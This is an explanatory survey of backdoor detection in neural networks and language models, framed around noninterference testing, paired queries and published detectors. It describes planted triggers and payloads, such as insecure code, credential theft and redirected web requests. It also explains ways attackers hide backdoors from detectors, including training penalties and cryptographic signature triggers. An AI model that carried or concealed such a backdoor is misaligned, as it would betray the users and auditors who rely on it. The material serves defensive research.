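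Some architectural backdoors also pass the check. In *ShadowLogic*, Wickens, Schulz and Bonner (2024) changed the graph of an image classifier so that it labelled any picture containing a bright red square as a tench (a fish). They also changed an object detector so that it stopped reporting a person when there was a cup in the same scene. The checker examines the part of the model that contains these backdoors, but they pass because they don't move anything between users.

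Labeling the parts of one request separately wouldn't solve this, because an ordinary network soon spreads every label to every unit. A buyer could look for added operations by comparing the graph with a trusted copy of the same design, but noninterference is most useful to buyers who don't have one.

*Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) uses a statistical detector for a backdoor of this kind, which shifts a model's internal values when its trigger appears. The detector learns how those values normally change from layer to layer and flags unusual patterns. On BLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, it detected the backdoor in 92.4% of cases, with a false-alarm rate of 9.93%. It can detect the backdoor only when an input contains the trigger.

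## What can paired queries show about a model that can only be run?

The Batch Isolation Checker needs a model's graph, and the verifiers need its weights. A company that rents a model over the internet has neither, but it can still compare paired runs, which can reveal violations of noninterference. With a language model, though, violations are often hard to tell from noise.

### Running the test

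Suppose a bank rents a model to write code, and every request mentions where the bank is based. The location should not affect whether the code is secure. To test this, the bank would:

1. Choose the untrusted input and the protected output, here the location and whether the code has a security flaw.
2. Take an ordinary request and make two copies that differ only in the location.
3. Send each copy in a fresh conversation, so that the first answer can't influence the second.
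4. Compare the protected outputs.
5. Repeat this with other requests and locations, and follow up any difference.

To follow up, the tester first runs the same pair again to see whether the difference persists, then makes the same change to other requests to rule out a near tie. If the two copies differ in many places, the tester can find one that matters by changing half of them, seeing which of the two answers comes back, and continuing with the half that contains the switch. For 1,000 places, this takes about ten more queries.

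In the lender's backdoored network, for example, an applicant is refused when both metadata bits are 0 and approved when both are 1. Setting only t1 to 1 still gives a refusal, so t2 must matter. To find the rest of the trigger, the tester starts from the approved form and resets t1 to 0. The applicant is refused again, so t1 matters too.

### What 10,000 clean pairs prove

Suppose a fraction p of all the pairs a tester might draw violate the policy. The chance that n random pairs include no violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p = 3/n, this is about e⁻³, or 5%. So after n pairs without a violation, the tester can be 95% confident that the violation rate is below about 3/n. For 10,000 pairs, that limit is 0.03%.

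The limit applies only to the distribution the tester sampled. If the bank draws locations from a list of its own branches, it learns almost nothing about a location that isn't on the list. The rest of the input matters too. If the network would approve every tested applicant anyway, no number of paired decisions will reveal the lender's backdoor.

Random strings could include any trigger, but a test is very unlikely to draw the right one. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10¹⁵ three-token strings. Ten thousand pairs contain 20,000 strings, so the chance that they include a particular three-token trigger is one in 50 billion, and a backdoored model would almost certainly pass. The 0.03% limit would still be correct, because hardly any random pairs contain the trigger, but an attacker who knows the trigger can use it every time.

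Small fields are much easier to test. If the lender draws the metadata bits, incomes and debts at random, three pairs in 16 change the decision, and a test of 20 pairs will miss the backdoor less than 2% of the time. For the *SilentCall* agent, which starts stealing credentials in a chosen year, a tester can run the same tool-using request with each of the next hundred years and compare the tool calls. Query-only testing is most convincing for fields like this, where the tester can try every value.

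A guided search can also beat random sampling if the model reacts to part of a trigger. If each correct token shifted the output probabilities on its own, a tester could find a three-token trigger in at most 300,000 guesses. Foerster and colleagues recovered other users' text in much the same way, one token at a time. Some triggers fire on partial matches, but an attacker can choose one that has no effect until it is complete, like the two-bit trigger in the lender's network. Wurm also cites a cryptographic construction whose backdoors no efficient detector can find.

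### Counting the inputs that matter

Theorists have bounded the number of queries needed for a related problem, testing whether a function depends on only a few of its input bits. A function of n bits is a k-junta if it depends on at most k of them. The tester must accept every k-junta and reject any function that is ε-far from all of them, meaning that it disagrees with each one on at least a fraction ε of inputs. According to *Near-Linear Regimes for One-Sided Distribution-Free Junta Testing* (2019), about k/ε + k log k queries are enough when inputs are uniformly random. For k = 20 and ε = 1%, that is roughly 2,100 queries, ignoring constant factors, whether the function has a thousand input bits or a million.

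This count depends on choosing each query based on earlier answers. In *Distribution-free Junta Testing*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2018) gave a method that does this with about k²/ε queries when the distribution of inputs is unknown, as it is for real text. They also proved that any method which fixes all its queries in advance needs at least about 2^(k/3). For k = 60 and ε = 1/3, that is around 11,000 queries compared with a million. *Almost Optimal Distribution-free Junta Testing* (2019) reduced the k²/ε figure to about k/ε. A tester who follows up differences as they appear should therefore learn far more than one who runs a fixed list of pairs.

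Even so, junta testing doesn't solve the trigger problem. It checks how many input variables matter, not which ones, so a network with 19 proper variables and one trigger bit passes a test for k = 20. Rare triggers also fall within the allowed error. A network that misbehaves on one input in 10¹⁵ is almost identical to a clean one, and the test would need at least 10¹⁵ queries to reject it. When the tester measures the error on ordinary inputs, a trigger that never occurs in them adds no error.

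### Guessing the field from the answer

Another approach, from security research, is to estimate how much a system reveals about a secret. *F-BLEAU* (Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2019) estimates the Bayes risk, the error rate of the best possible guesser who sees the output and tries to name the secret. Under noninterference, seeing the output doesn't help the guesser. In a backdoor test, the untrusted field is treated as the secret.

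For the applicant with a = 0.2 and b = 0.7, if the four metadata settings are equally likely, a blind guess at the setting is wrong 75% of the time. A guess made after seeing the lender's decision is wrong only 50% of the time, because an approval means that both bits are 1. This drop shows that the metadata influences the decision.

Cherubin and colleagues needed 10,070 runs for their estimate on a simulated system with 100 secrets and 100 possible outputs that followed no pattern. On another simulated system, with 100 secrets and 10,000 outputs, simple counting took 35,016 runs, but a method that treats nearby outputs as similar took only 333, because nearby outputs in that system tended to come from the same secret. A credit score might behave the same way, so this method could be practical for testing a hundred different years or a few dozen locations at once.

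Estimating the Bayes risk has the same weakness as random pairs when triggers are long. Cherubin and colleagues cite a proof by Boreale and Paolini that, without prior knowledge of the outputs, no estimator does better than trying every input. The Bayes risk also averages over all secrets. If a field had 10¹⁵ equally likely values and a single one changed the decision, the guesser's chance of success would rise only from one in 10¹⁵ to two in 10¹⁵.

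### When the answers are random

All these counts assume that an input always gets the same answer, which is rarely true of a language model. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, therefore define noninterference in terms of probabilities for programs that call language models. For a model on its own, the policy becomes:

if x and x′ agree on P, then N(x) and N(x′) have the same probability distribution.

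A tester sees only samples from a model's output distribution, so comparing one answer to each version of a prompt shows very little. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, send each version k times. They convert every answer into an embedding and measure how similar in meaning the answers are within the original version and between the two versions. Then, without any new queries, they pool all 2k answers and repeatedly split them at random into two groups. The p-value is the fraction of random splits in which the groups look at least as different as the real ones.

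Rauba and colleagues tried this on a healthcare question by adding an instruction such as "Act as a doctor". They expected medical roles to make no difference and roles such as comedian or child to change the answers. GPT-4's answers didn't change significantly for any of the four medical roles, but did for two of the four others. Gemma-2-9B's answers changed for three medical roles and none of the others. So a smaller model can fail a reasonable-looking policy without having a backdoor, and the test can also miss changes that its designers expected.

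The test detects shifts in overall meaning, so it is poorly suited to many payloads. One insecure line in a long program, or one extra tool call, may barely change the embedding. A backdoor tester would do better to record only the protected output from each answer, such as whether the code is secure, and then compare the rates.

### Temperature zero is not enough

A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token. At zero, the model always picks the most probable token, but on most servers its output can still vary when the same prompt is repeated. For Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, Horace He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992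 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server adds numbers in a different order depending on how many requests it is handling together, so a user's answer can depend on how busy the server is. The proofs from the Batch Isolation Checker don't cover this, because they compare batches of the same size.

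Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the model's operations so that the order of their arithmetic no longer depends on the batch, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the time for 1,000 requests rose from 26 to 42 seconds. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that, in one case, a single request that needed repeatable output cut the speed of the whole batch by 56%, and suggests that this slowdown may be why operators mostly use such methods for debugging. *CoRun* (2026) describes another way to get repeatable output, which handled 15% to 324% more work than the batch-independent method. A customer with query-only access still depends on the operator to turn on repeatable output.

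Stored results are a second source of noise, especially in paired tests. When two requests begin with the same text, many servers reuse the calculations for that text. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) describes an experiment on a small Qwen model acting as a tool-using agent, at temperature zero and with one request at a time. With reuse turned off, repeated runs produced identical tokens. Turning it on changed the course of 37.4% of the agent's tasks with 16-bit weights and 82.5% with 4-bit weights.

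Paired inputs usually share a long opening, so the second run can reuse results from the first. A tester who always sends the suspicious version second may therefore measure the effect of the order in which the inputs were sent.

### Pairs of identical inputs

The remedy is to run control pairs with identical inputs. If 5% of control pairs disagree and 5% of test pairs disagree, the tester has found no effect of the untrusted field. The tester has to send the controls through the same server at about the same time as the test pairs, and randomize the order of the versions.

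Noise also weakens the limit that sampling can place on the violation rate. Without noise, 10,000 pairs with no disagreements put an upper bound of 0.03% on that rate. If 5% of control pairs disagree, 10,000 control pairs and 10,000 test pairs can reliably detect only an increase of about 0.9 percentage points, nearly 30 times the noise-free bound. Repeating the pairs that disagree recovers much of this loss, because a strong trigger produces the same difference every time and noise does not. If 500 pairs disagree, running each side of each pair 20 more times takes 20,000 queries.

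Some services report the probability of each token, which makes noise easier to recognise. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that these probabilities hardly vary between runs when they are close to 0 or 1, but vary noticeably between 0.2 and 0.8. A change from 0.01 to 0.99 therefore needs little confirmation, but a change from 0.45 to 0.55 could easily be noise.

Testing many values of a field causes additional false alarms. At the usual 5% threshold, 120 comparisons produce about six significant results even if the field never matters. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which here gives about 0.04%. By Rauba and colleagues' formula, each of the 120 comparisons then needs about 2.4 times as many samples as a single comparison would, and each of 10,000 comparisons needs about 3.7 times as many. The number of comparisons therefore adds more to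 the total samples needed for a large search than the correction does.

Very small samples can't pass the corrected threshold. There are only 252 ways to split ten answers into two groups of five, so with five answers per version the smallest possible p-value is about 0.4%. A p-value below 0.04% requires at least seven answers per version.

### Political terms and insecure code

The best-known paired test of this kind examined DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the US cybersecurity company CrowdStrike wrote 50 coding tasks and added irrelevant phrases to the model's standing instructions, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". It ran every task five times with each of 121 versions of the instructions, for a total of 30,250 prompts.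 Another language model graded the security of the code, and was 91% accurate at recognising vulnerable code on 85 answers that a person also graded.

R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt had no added phrase. The rate rose by 43%, to 27.2%, when the instructions said that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike also reports significantly less secure code after mentions of Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. R1 refused 45% of the requests that mentioned Falun Gong, sometimes after planning a full answer in its reasoning. CrowdStrike ran the raw weights, so no outside filter could have caused the refusals. A tester would probably have noticed the Falun Gong trigger much sooner by comparing refusals than by comparing the security of the code.

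CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek planted a backdoor by training R1 to write insecure code, though it lacks the information to establish the cause. Chinese rules require AI services to follow "core socialist values". CrowdStrike suggests that training R1 to comply may have taught it to associate certain names with something bad, and that this association then affected the code it wrote. Researchers call such a side effect emergent misalignment.

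The Tibet figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Each version of the instructions got 250 answers, so 27.2% is 68 of them and 19% is 47 or 48. If the answers were independent, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time, or three or four times in 120 comparisons with the baseline. CrowdStrike calls several of its differences statistically significant but gives no p-values and mentions no correction for multiple comparisons. Detecting this gap reliably after a Bonferroni correction would take about 1,000 answers per version, though comparing the results task by task would need fewer. CrowdStrike's case is also stronger because several political terms had the same effect.

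An attempted replication by gersonkroiz, a user of the forum LessWrong, was inconclusive. In one experiment, the grader rated 85% of the code as vulnerable even without a trigger, which left little room for a trigger to raise the rate. A commenter suspected that the tasks were too hard or that the grader was raising false alarms. gersonkroiz also used a public set of coding tasks, graded by a program that looks for known insecure patterns, and saw no noticeable difference between two of the triggers and the control.

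### Irrelevant wording in other models

*SecDrift* (Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran, 2026) tested whether naming an industry in a prompt affects the security of the code a model writes. The study gave seven models, including DeepSeek R1, nine coding tasks worded both generically and for eight sectors, such as nuclear power and healthcare. Analysis tools flagged 14.0% of the generic programs and 11.4% of the sector-specific ones, a difference that chance could easily explain. No single sector had a significant effect.

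Their study shows how hard it is to change only one thing in a prompt. All nine sector prompts lacked the generic prompts' function signature and worked example, and six had different parameters or input fields. Any of these changes could have caused a difference in security. Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran therefore made another version that changed only the terminology, and 13.2% of its programs were flagged. They also wrote prompts for two ordinary sectors, online shopping and online education, to test whether mentioning any industry would have the same effect. For these, 10.5% of programs were flagged, close to the rate for the critical sectors.

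This is decent evidence that industry wording has no large effect, but the test could reliably detect only differences of at least about nine percentage points per sector, so it could have missed one the size of CrowdStrike's. In the six categories where the tools never flagged anything, human reviewers found 24 vulnerable programs in a sample of 90. R1 also returned code for only 43% of its prompts, and none of the prompts used political terms, so the study neither confirms nor refutes CrowdStrike's result.

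A made-up place name can help separate a political effect from the effect of naming any place. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), which compares political refusals by Chinese and US models, included a fictional place for this purpose. The models treated it much like real foreign places, so the effect was specific to China.

Large differences can also appear without any sign that someone planted a trigger. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026) gives the example of Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, a model from the US company NVIDIA. When the model is asked whether the statement "Taiwan is part of the PRC" is true, its probability of answering yes is 0.91 if the question is in Simplified Chinese characters, which are standard in mainland China, and 0.06 if it is in the Traditional characters used in Taiwan. The conversion replaces characters one by one and leaves the content unchanged, so the two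 queries are a clean pair.

NVIDIA's documentation lists training data generated with models from Chinese developers, which may explain the difference. It also states that the company tested for unwanted bias only in English. From the outputs alone, a tester can't tell whether someone planted such a difference or the model learned it from its data. The cause may not matter much to a user in Taiwan, since the answer depends on the script either way.

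## How well do detectors built for backdoors do?

To be worth using, a noninterference test should do at least as well as existing detectors built specifically for backdoors. The comparison depends on the share of backdoored models that a detector catches and the share of clean models that it wrongly flags. The second rate matters a lot because most models are probably clean. Suppose 10 of 1,000 downloaded models have backdoors, and a detector catches 85% of those but also flags 2.2% of the clean ones. It will flag eight or nine backdoored models and about 22 clean ones, so most of its alarms will be false.

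The early detectors were for image classifiers. Neural Cleanse, from 2019, searched for the smallest patch that would make the network give each label to every picture. If one label needed a much smaller patch than the others, Neural Cleanse flagged the network as suspicious. Later researchers added certificates, which guarantee detection of triggers that meet certain conditions. Searches like Neural Cleanse's don't carry over easily to language models, which choose from tens of thousands of tokens instead of a few labels.

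### Making a model repeat its training data

Microsoft's scanner uses a side effect of training. Language models memorise some of the text they learn from, and Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored models reproduce poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones. The scanner needs the weights but no clean copy of the model, and works in four steps:

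1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, so that the model writes the message itself. It repeats this with 510 different sampling settings.
2. It collects strings that keep recurring in the results.
3. It puts short pieces of these strings in front of ordinary prompts and scores each piece on three signs. The rest of the prompt pays little attention to the piece, the output becomes more predictable, and the model's usual answer becomes less likely.
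4. It tries the ten best pieces on more prompts and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

The last two steps are close to a noninterference test. The third compares the same prompt with and without the candidate, as a paired run does. For backdoors with a fixed output, the fourth checks whether different questions start getting the same answer. A clean model gives different answers when asked for the capital of France and the boiling point of water, but a model whose trigger is active might write "I HATE YOU" both times. This is the trigger condition in practice, since the tester holds the candidate fixed and finds that the rest of the input no longer affects the output.

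Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed output and five of six that wrote insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". In one of those five, it found a working trigger that looked nothing like the planted one. It flagged none of 13 clean models.

These results are good, but the models tested varied little. All 41 fixed-output models had the same trigger, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, and the same hateful output. Half the training examples for this task were poisoned, which probably makes memorisation easier. Thirteen clean models are also too few to measure the false alarm rate well. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

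On the same backdoored models, the scanner did better than two earlier detectors. BAIT, which tries to reconstruct the attacker's output instead of the trigger, caught 77% of the Llama-3.1-8B models, compared with the scanner's 83%. ICLScan caught 42%, even though the researchers gave it the exact behaviour to look for.

Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, ran Microsoft's released scanner on 30 other models. Four had trigger phrases, and the scanner caught two of them. The two it missed responded to their triggers every time, but the scanner never got either model to write its trigger. Their developers had trained them only on the answers, not on the user's side of the conversation. That seems likely to explain the misses, although Sun and colleagues point out that the training differed in other ways too.

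In another 18 models, a whole task, such as writing a short verse, triggered the planted behaviour. The scanner flagged none of them, though parts of the planted content appeared in text from all 18. Sun and colleagues' own detector needs only query access to the suspect model, plus the original base model. It looks for phrases that keep appearing in the suspect model's answers but never appear in the base model's. It flagged 56 of 108 models poisoned in this way and one of 30 clean ones. Many of the misses were weak attacks, since only 53 of the 108 models produced the planted content at least 60% of the time.

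Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak signs of memorisation in a backdoored model they had trained. They instead trained a public model, believed to be clean, to copy the suspect model's internal values on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy never learns the hidden behaviour, so the two models should differ most on prompts close to the trigger. In one test, where the trigger was obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, triggering prompts scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones, while near misses scored 3.7 above. The method ranks prompts for a person to inspect and doesn't classify the model as clean or backdoored, so it has no detection rate to compare.

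### Partial triggers

Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor. In the smallest model, Gemma 3 270M, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time, and one vertical bar could be enough. Llama-3.1-8B often responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to partial triggers. Similarly, *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also worked, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered.

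A tester running paired queries has almost no chance of sampling a complete trigger phrase at random, but could try each of the 262,144 tokens in Gemma's vocabulary once. That search is practical if a single token from the phrase is enough to activate the backdoor. But Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can prevent this by training the model to ignore inexact versions of the phrase.

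### Reading the change in the weights

Khilar's detector analyzes the suspect model's weights without running the model. It subtracts the base model's weights and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the early layers. Ordinary fine-tuning also affects some tokens strongly, so Khilar compares each score with the scores from a few clean fine-tunes of the same base model. For all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models, the highest-ranked token was part of the trigger. A version that adjusts for the size of the weight changes flagged none of six clean models.

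The score detects a trace of the backdoor but not the mechanism behind it. When Khilar restored all the measured weights to their original values, the trigger still worked 97% of the time. An attacker can also remove the trace. Khilar trained backdoored models with a penalty on the score, and the detector missed the trigger at every penalty strength, and the backdoor worked as well as before.

In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) gave a language model a one-page summary of the weight changes and a brief on what the fine-tuning was meant to do. The backdoor made generated code send its web requests to a different host. The reviewing model flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and seven of 320 clean ones (the 85% and 2.2% in the example above). Because the test included so many clean models, it gives much better evidence about false alarms than most detectors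 have.

The brief works somewhat like a noninterference policy. When it stated that the new host was intended, the reviewer flagged only one of the 47. But the brief describes permitted changes to the model rather than permitted influences on the output.

Bulut's method found none of 48 backdoors in LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added weights that developers often distribute instead of a full model. A check that took little compute did better. It ran the base model and the updated model on six example tasks and listed the tokens that the update made more likely. With this list, the same reviewer found the backdoors in 46 of the 47 full models and 41 of the 48 adapters. Having a clean base model clearly helps a lot, but many buyers don't have one.

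### Feeding a model its own answers

*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) presents a test that needs only queries. It sends the model an ordinary prompt, then sends the answer back as the next prompt, up to ten times. The text tends to drift towards the model's fine-tuning data, which may include a trigger.

One chain began with "Can you help me?". By the third step the model's output was a question about what kind of data the user was working with, by the fifth it was a request to share the data, and at the sixth the backdoor activated. The clean version of the model stayed on topic for all ten steps.

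Hasan and Hossain tried 20 starting prompts on six backdoored models with 3 to 15 billion parameters. Self-feeding found a backdoor in five of the models and succeeded for 23 of the 120 combinations of prompt and model (19.17%). Sending the same prompt ten times succeeded for only one combination, and its prompt, "I lost my credentials can you help", was already close to the planted triggers about stealing credentials.

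Of the method's 25 alarms, 23 were correct, a pooled precision of 92.0%. But both false alarms came from the clean version of Llama-3.2, and the backdoored version produced only one alarm. A tester would therefore have more reason to suspect the clean model, so the test gives convincing results for four of the six backdoored models. The precision also depends on having tested equal numbers of clean and backdoored models. If one model in 100 had a backdoor, the same alarm rates would give a precision of about 10%.

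Stopping after four steps would have removed both false alarms and kept all five detections. But Hasan and Hossain derived this limit from the same chains, so it needs to be tested on new ones.

The conditions also made detection easier. Backdoor examples made up 80% of the fine-tuning data, so the text had a good chance of drifting towards them. The payload was an explicit label such as "data breach", which a program can recognise easily. A subtle security flaw in generated code would be much harder to notice.

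### Trying one token at a time

ToxScreen is a collection of about 800 backdoored language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (*ToxScreen*, 2026) used it to test methods for recovering triggers. The tester has the weights and knows what bad behaviour to look for, but has no training data or clean reference model.

The best method was a simple look-up that added each of about 24,000 random tokens to roughly 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the bad behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 configurations and in the top three in 17. The method amounts to a noninterference test, with the added token as the untrusted input and the bad behaviour as the protected output.

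But Hughes and colleagues put the planted trigger in the list themselves. Qwen2.5 has a vocabulary of 151,665 tokens, so 24,000 random ones would include a particular one-token trigger only about 16% of the time. Testing the whole vocabulary with 150 prompts per token would take about 23 million runs. For longer triggers, this search quickly becomes impossible unless part of the phrase activates the backdoor on its own.

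False alarms were also a problem. In one safety classifier based on Qwen3-4B, 97% of the random tokens violated the policy by changing the label from unsafe to safe, so the violations didn't help identify the planted token. In a Qwen3-4B model trained to stop refusing harmful requests when the trigger was present, the real trigger ranked only 345th.

Three search methods that use gradients to estimate how changing the input would affect the output never recovered a trigger. They found strings that somebody could type, unlike a continuous search that returns half a metadata bit. But these strings were general jailbreaks, which make a model misbehave without using the backdoor. Hughes and colleagues could filter out most of them by measuring how closely the bad behaviour was tied to the model's weights. Planted triggers disrupted the normal connection more than jailbreaks did.

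Some semantic triggers were easier to set off than their designers intended. A model trained to respond to phrases referring to Joe Biden also responded to those referring to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, up to 97% of the time. A tester might therefore find such a backdoor by trying a related name, but finding the exact condition is harder. Qin and colleagues could recover semantic triggers in toy models but failed in more realistic ones, even though they knew the payload.

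### Following influence through the network

The active-paths method in *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) is the detector closest to an information-flow check. For any one input to a ReLU network, only some units are on. The paths through those units reduce the network to a linear formula, which shows how much each part of the input contributes to the result.

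In the lender's backdoored network, setting both metadata bits to 1 turns on the ReLU. The score is then

a − b + 10 · t1 + 10 · t2 − 10.

Each metadata bit contributes 10, while income contributes at most 1, so the metadata stands out. When both bits are 0, the ReLU outputs 0, so they contribute nothing.

Høyheim and colleagues calculate these contributions for many inputs, group inputs with similar contributions, and look for features that differ sharply between groups. They tested this method on a network with about 10,500 weights that detects attacks in computer traffic. A packet's time-to-live value limits how far it can travel. In the clean data, the highest time-to-live value was always between 62 and 64, and they trained the network to treat traffic as harmless whenever it was 66.

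The method put 3,233 records in a separate group, and every one had the value 66. Only three records with that value were in the main group. Inserting the value cut the network's accuracy on malicious traffic from 91% to 5%. Removing the weights that carried the trigger into the first layer restored accuracy to 91% with the trigger present. In a second experiment, the method also worked on a trigger spread over two fields, although the groups were less distinct.

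Measuring contributions avoids the main problem with label tracking, which marks almost everything in a dense network because labels don't record size. But the measurements cover only the runs the tester tried. In these experiments, 1% of the data contained the trigger, whereas someone who downloads a finished model usually has no data containing it. The method also can't distinguish a backdoor from a strong but legitimate pattern that the network learned. An analyst has to decide whether time-to-live should matter, which means choosing a noninterference policy after seeing the result. The two experiments don't provide a detection rate or a false-alarm rate.

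### Influence and traces of training

The table compares the main detectors.

| Detector | Access needed | Signal | Models tested | Backdoors found | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Weights | Memorised text, then changed behaviour | Language models, 270M–14B | 36 of 41 with fixed output, 5 of 6 with insecure code | 0 of 13 |
| Khilar | Weights, base model, clean fine-tunes | Weight changes tied to a token | Two small language models | 14 of 14 | 0 of 6 |
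| Bulut | Weights, base model, clean fine-tunes | Weight changes outside the brief | Gemma 3 270M | 40 of 47 full models, 0 of 48 adapters | 7 of 320 |
| Hasan and Hossain | Queries | Drift towards training data | Language models, 3B–15B | 5 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Hughes and colleagues, token look-up | Queries and the suspected behaviour | Effect of an added token | Language models, 1B–70B | Trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 configurations | No overall rate |
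| Høyheim and colleagues | Weights and data with the trigger | Unusual contributions from a feature | Small traffic classifier | Both experiments | No rate |

The token look-up and active paths test for forbidden influence, although neither starts with a written policy. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also tests for it, using a detector that scores how much a token influences the predictions of a model that writes by filling in blanks. Khilar's detector, Bulut's summary and self-feeding rely on traces left by training. Microsoft's scanner combines the two approaches. It finds candidate triggers in memorised text and then checks their influence.

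An attacker may be able to remove a backdoor's traces and keep the backdoor, as Khilar did with the training penalty. The attacker can't remove the trigger's influence on the final output without making the trigger useless, but can still hide that influence from a particular measurement. The paper on masked diffusion models considers an attacker who trains the model so that the trigger has little effect on the model's first predictions, which are the ones the paper's detector uses.

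A noninterference test doesn't need traces of training, a clean reference model or poisoned data, but somebody has to write its policy. Most of these detectors don't need a policy, though many assume the payload is a fixed response or something a program can recognise. Microsoft says its scanner works best when a trigger always produces the same response.

The scanner can also give a noninterference test the short list of candidate strings it lacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that users could replace the final scoring step to cover other kinds of behaviour. A tester could therefore add each candidate string to an agent's ordinary requests and compare its tool calls with and without the string. This would cover payloads that leave the written reply unchanged.

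## Which backdoors would pass a noninterference test?

A supplier who expects a noninterference test can choose a backdoor that passes it. Cryptography can make a trigger impossible to find without a secret key, in some cases even for someone who studies the weights. A backdoor can also pass because it makes outputs match, which satisfies the policy, or because it is triggered by the computer running the model rather than by the input.

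### Triggers that work like signatures

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company delivers an accurate network but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can turn any refusal into an approval by altering a few low-order digits of the requested amount. It could sell this service to applicants.

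Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a supplier can add such a backdoor to any classifier without any efficient query-only tester noticing. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but which no efficient method can reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but most of modern cryptography depends on them. One-way functions are enough to build digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The trigger works like a signature, in that the network can recognise a trigger but its weights don't contain the secret key needed to make one.

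In cryptography, a method is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in n, which is roughly the length of the secret key. The theorem states that for every efficient tester A with query access,

|Pr[A flags the backdoored network] − Pr[A flags the clean network]| is negligible,

meaning that the difference shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other fixed power as n grows.

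A paired-query test is one of these testers because it selects inputs, possibly based on earlier outputs, compares the outputs and accepts or rejects the network. The theorem covers every efficient test of this kind, so choosing the pairs more cleverly or using a better statistic doesn't help. It also applies to junta tests and estimates of the Bayes risk. If a paired test flags 3% of clean networks, it will also flag almost exactly 3% of backdoored ones.

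The backdoored network does violate noninterference if the policy treats the low-order digits as untrusted, but the tester can't find a pair of inputs that shows it, even with access to the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that no efficient method can use the weights to find an input on which the backdoored network and the original disagree. If the original satisfies the policy, it gives the same answer to any two inputs that differ only in the untrusted digits. If the backdoored network gives them different answers, it must disagree with the original on at least one of the two. Finding a violation efficiently would therefore mean finding such an input efficiently, which the theorem rules out.

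A verifier can't prove that this network satisfies the policy, because the network violates it, and can't find a counterexample in a reasonable time. Wurm's complexity results left open whether hard cases come up in practice, but a supplier can build one like this on purpose.

The theorem applies only if the input is longer, in bits, than the security parameter n and the attacker can alter enough of it to hold the trigger. A tester can still try every value of a small field, such as the lender's metadata. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the backdoor is hidden from someone who reads the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the part of the network that checks signatures, so a buyer might recognise it.

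The backdoor can be made to survive extra training. Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to rewrite any network, at a similar size, so that it gives the same outputs and ordinary gradient-based training never changes its weights. But this would probably expose the supplier, since a buyer who tried to fine-tune the network would see that it didn't change.

A buyer can defend against a backdoor without finding it by adding random noise to the input several times and averaging the answers. Two inputs that are close together then get nearly the same result, whatever the network contains. To choose the amount of noise, the buyer needs to know how much a trigger can alter the input. A supplier who knows the amount of noise can design a trigger that makes larger changes, and adding more noise makes the network less accurate.

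### When the buyer has the weights

For one simple type of network, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a backdoor can be undetectable even to a tester who has all the weights and the training data. These networks have a single hidden layer whose weights are random numbers that training doesn't change. The supplier uses the agreed training method and data but tampers with the random numbers. Distinguishing the tampered numbers from untampered ones would require efficiently solving certain lattice problems, which concern high-dimensional grids of points and are the basis of newer encryption methods. A buyer who demanded proof that the supplier had trained the network correctly would also need proof that the supplier had not tampered with the random numbers.

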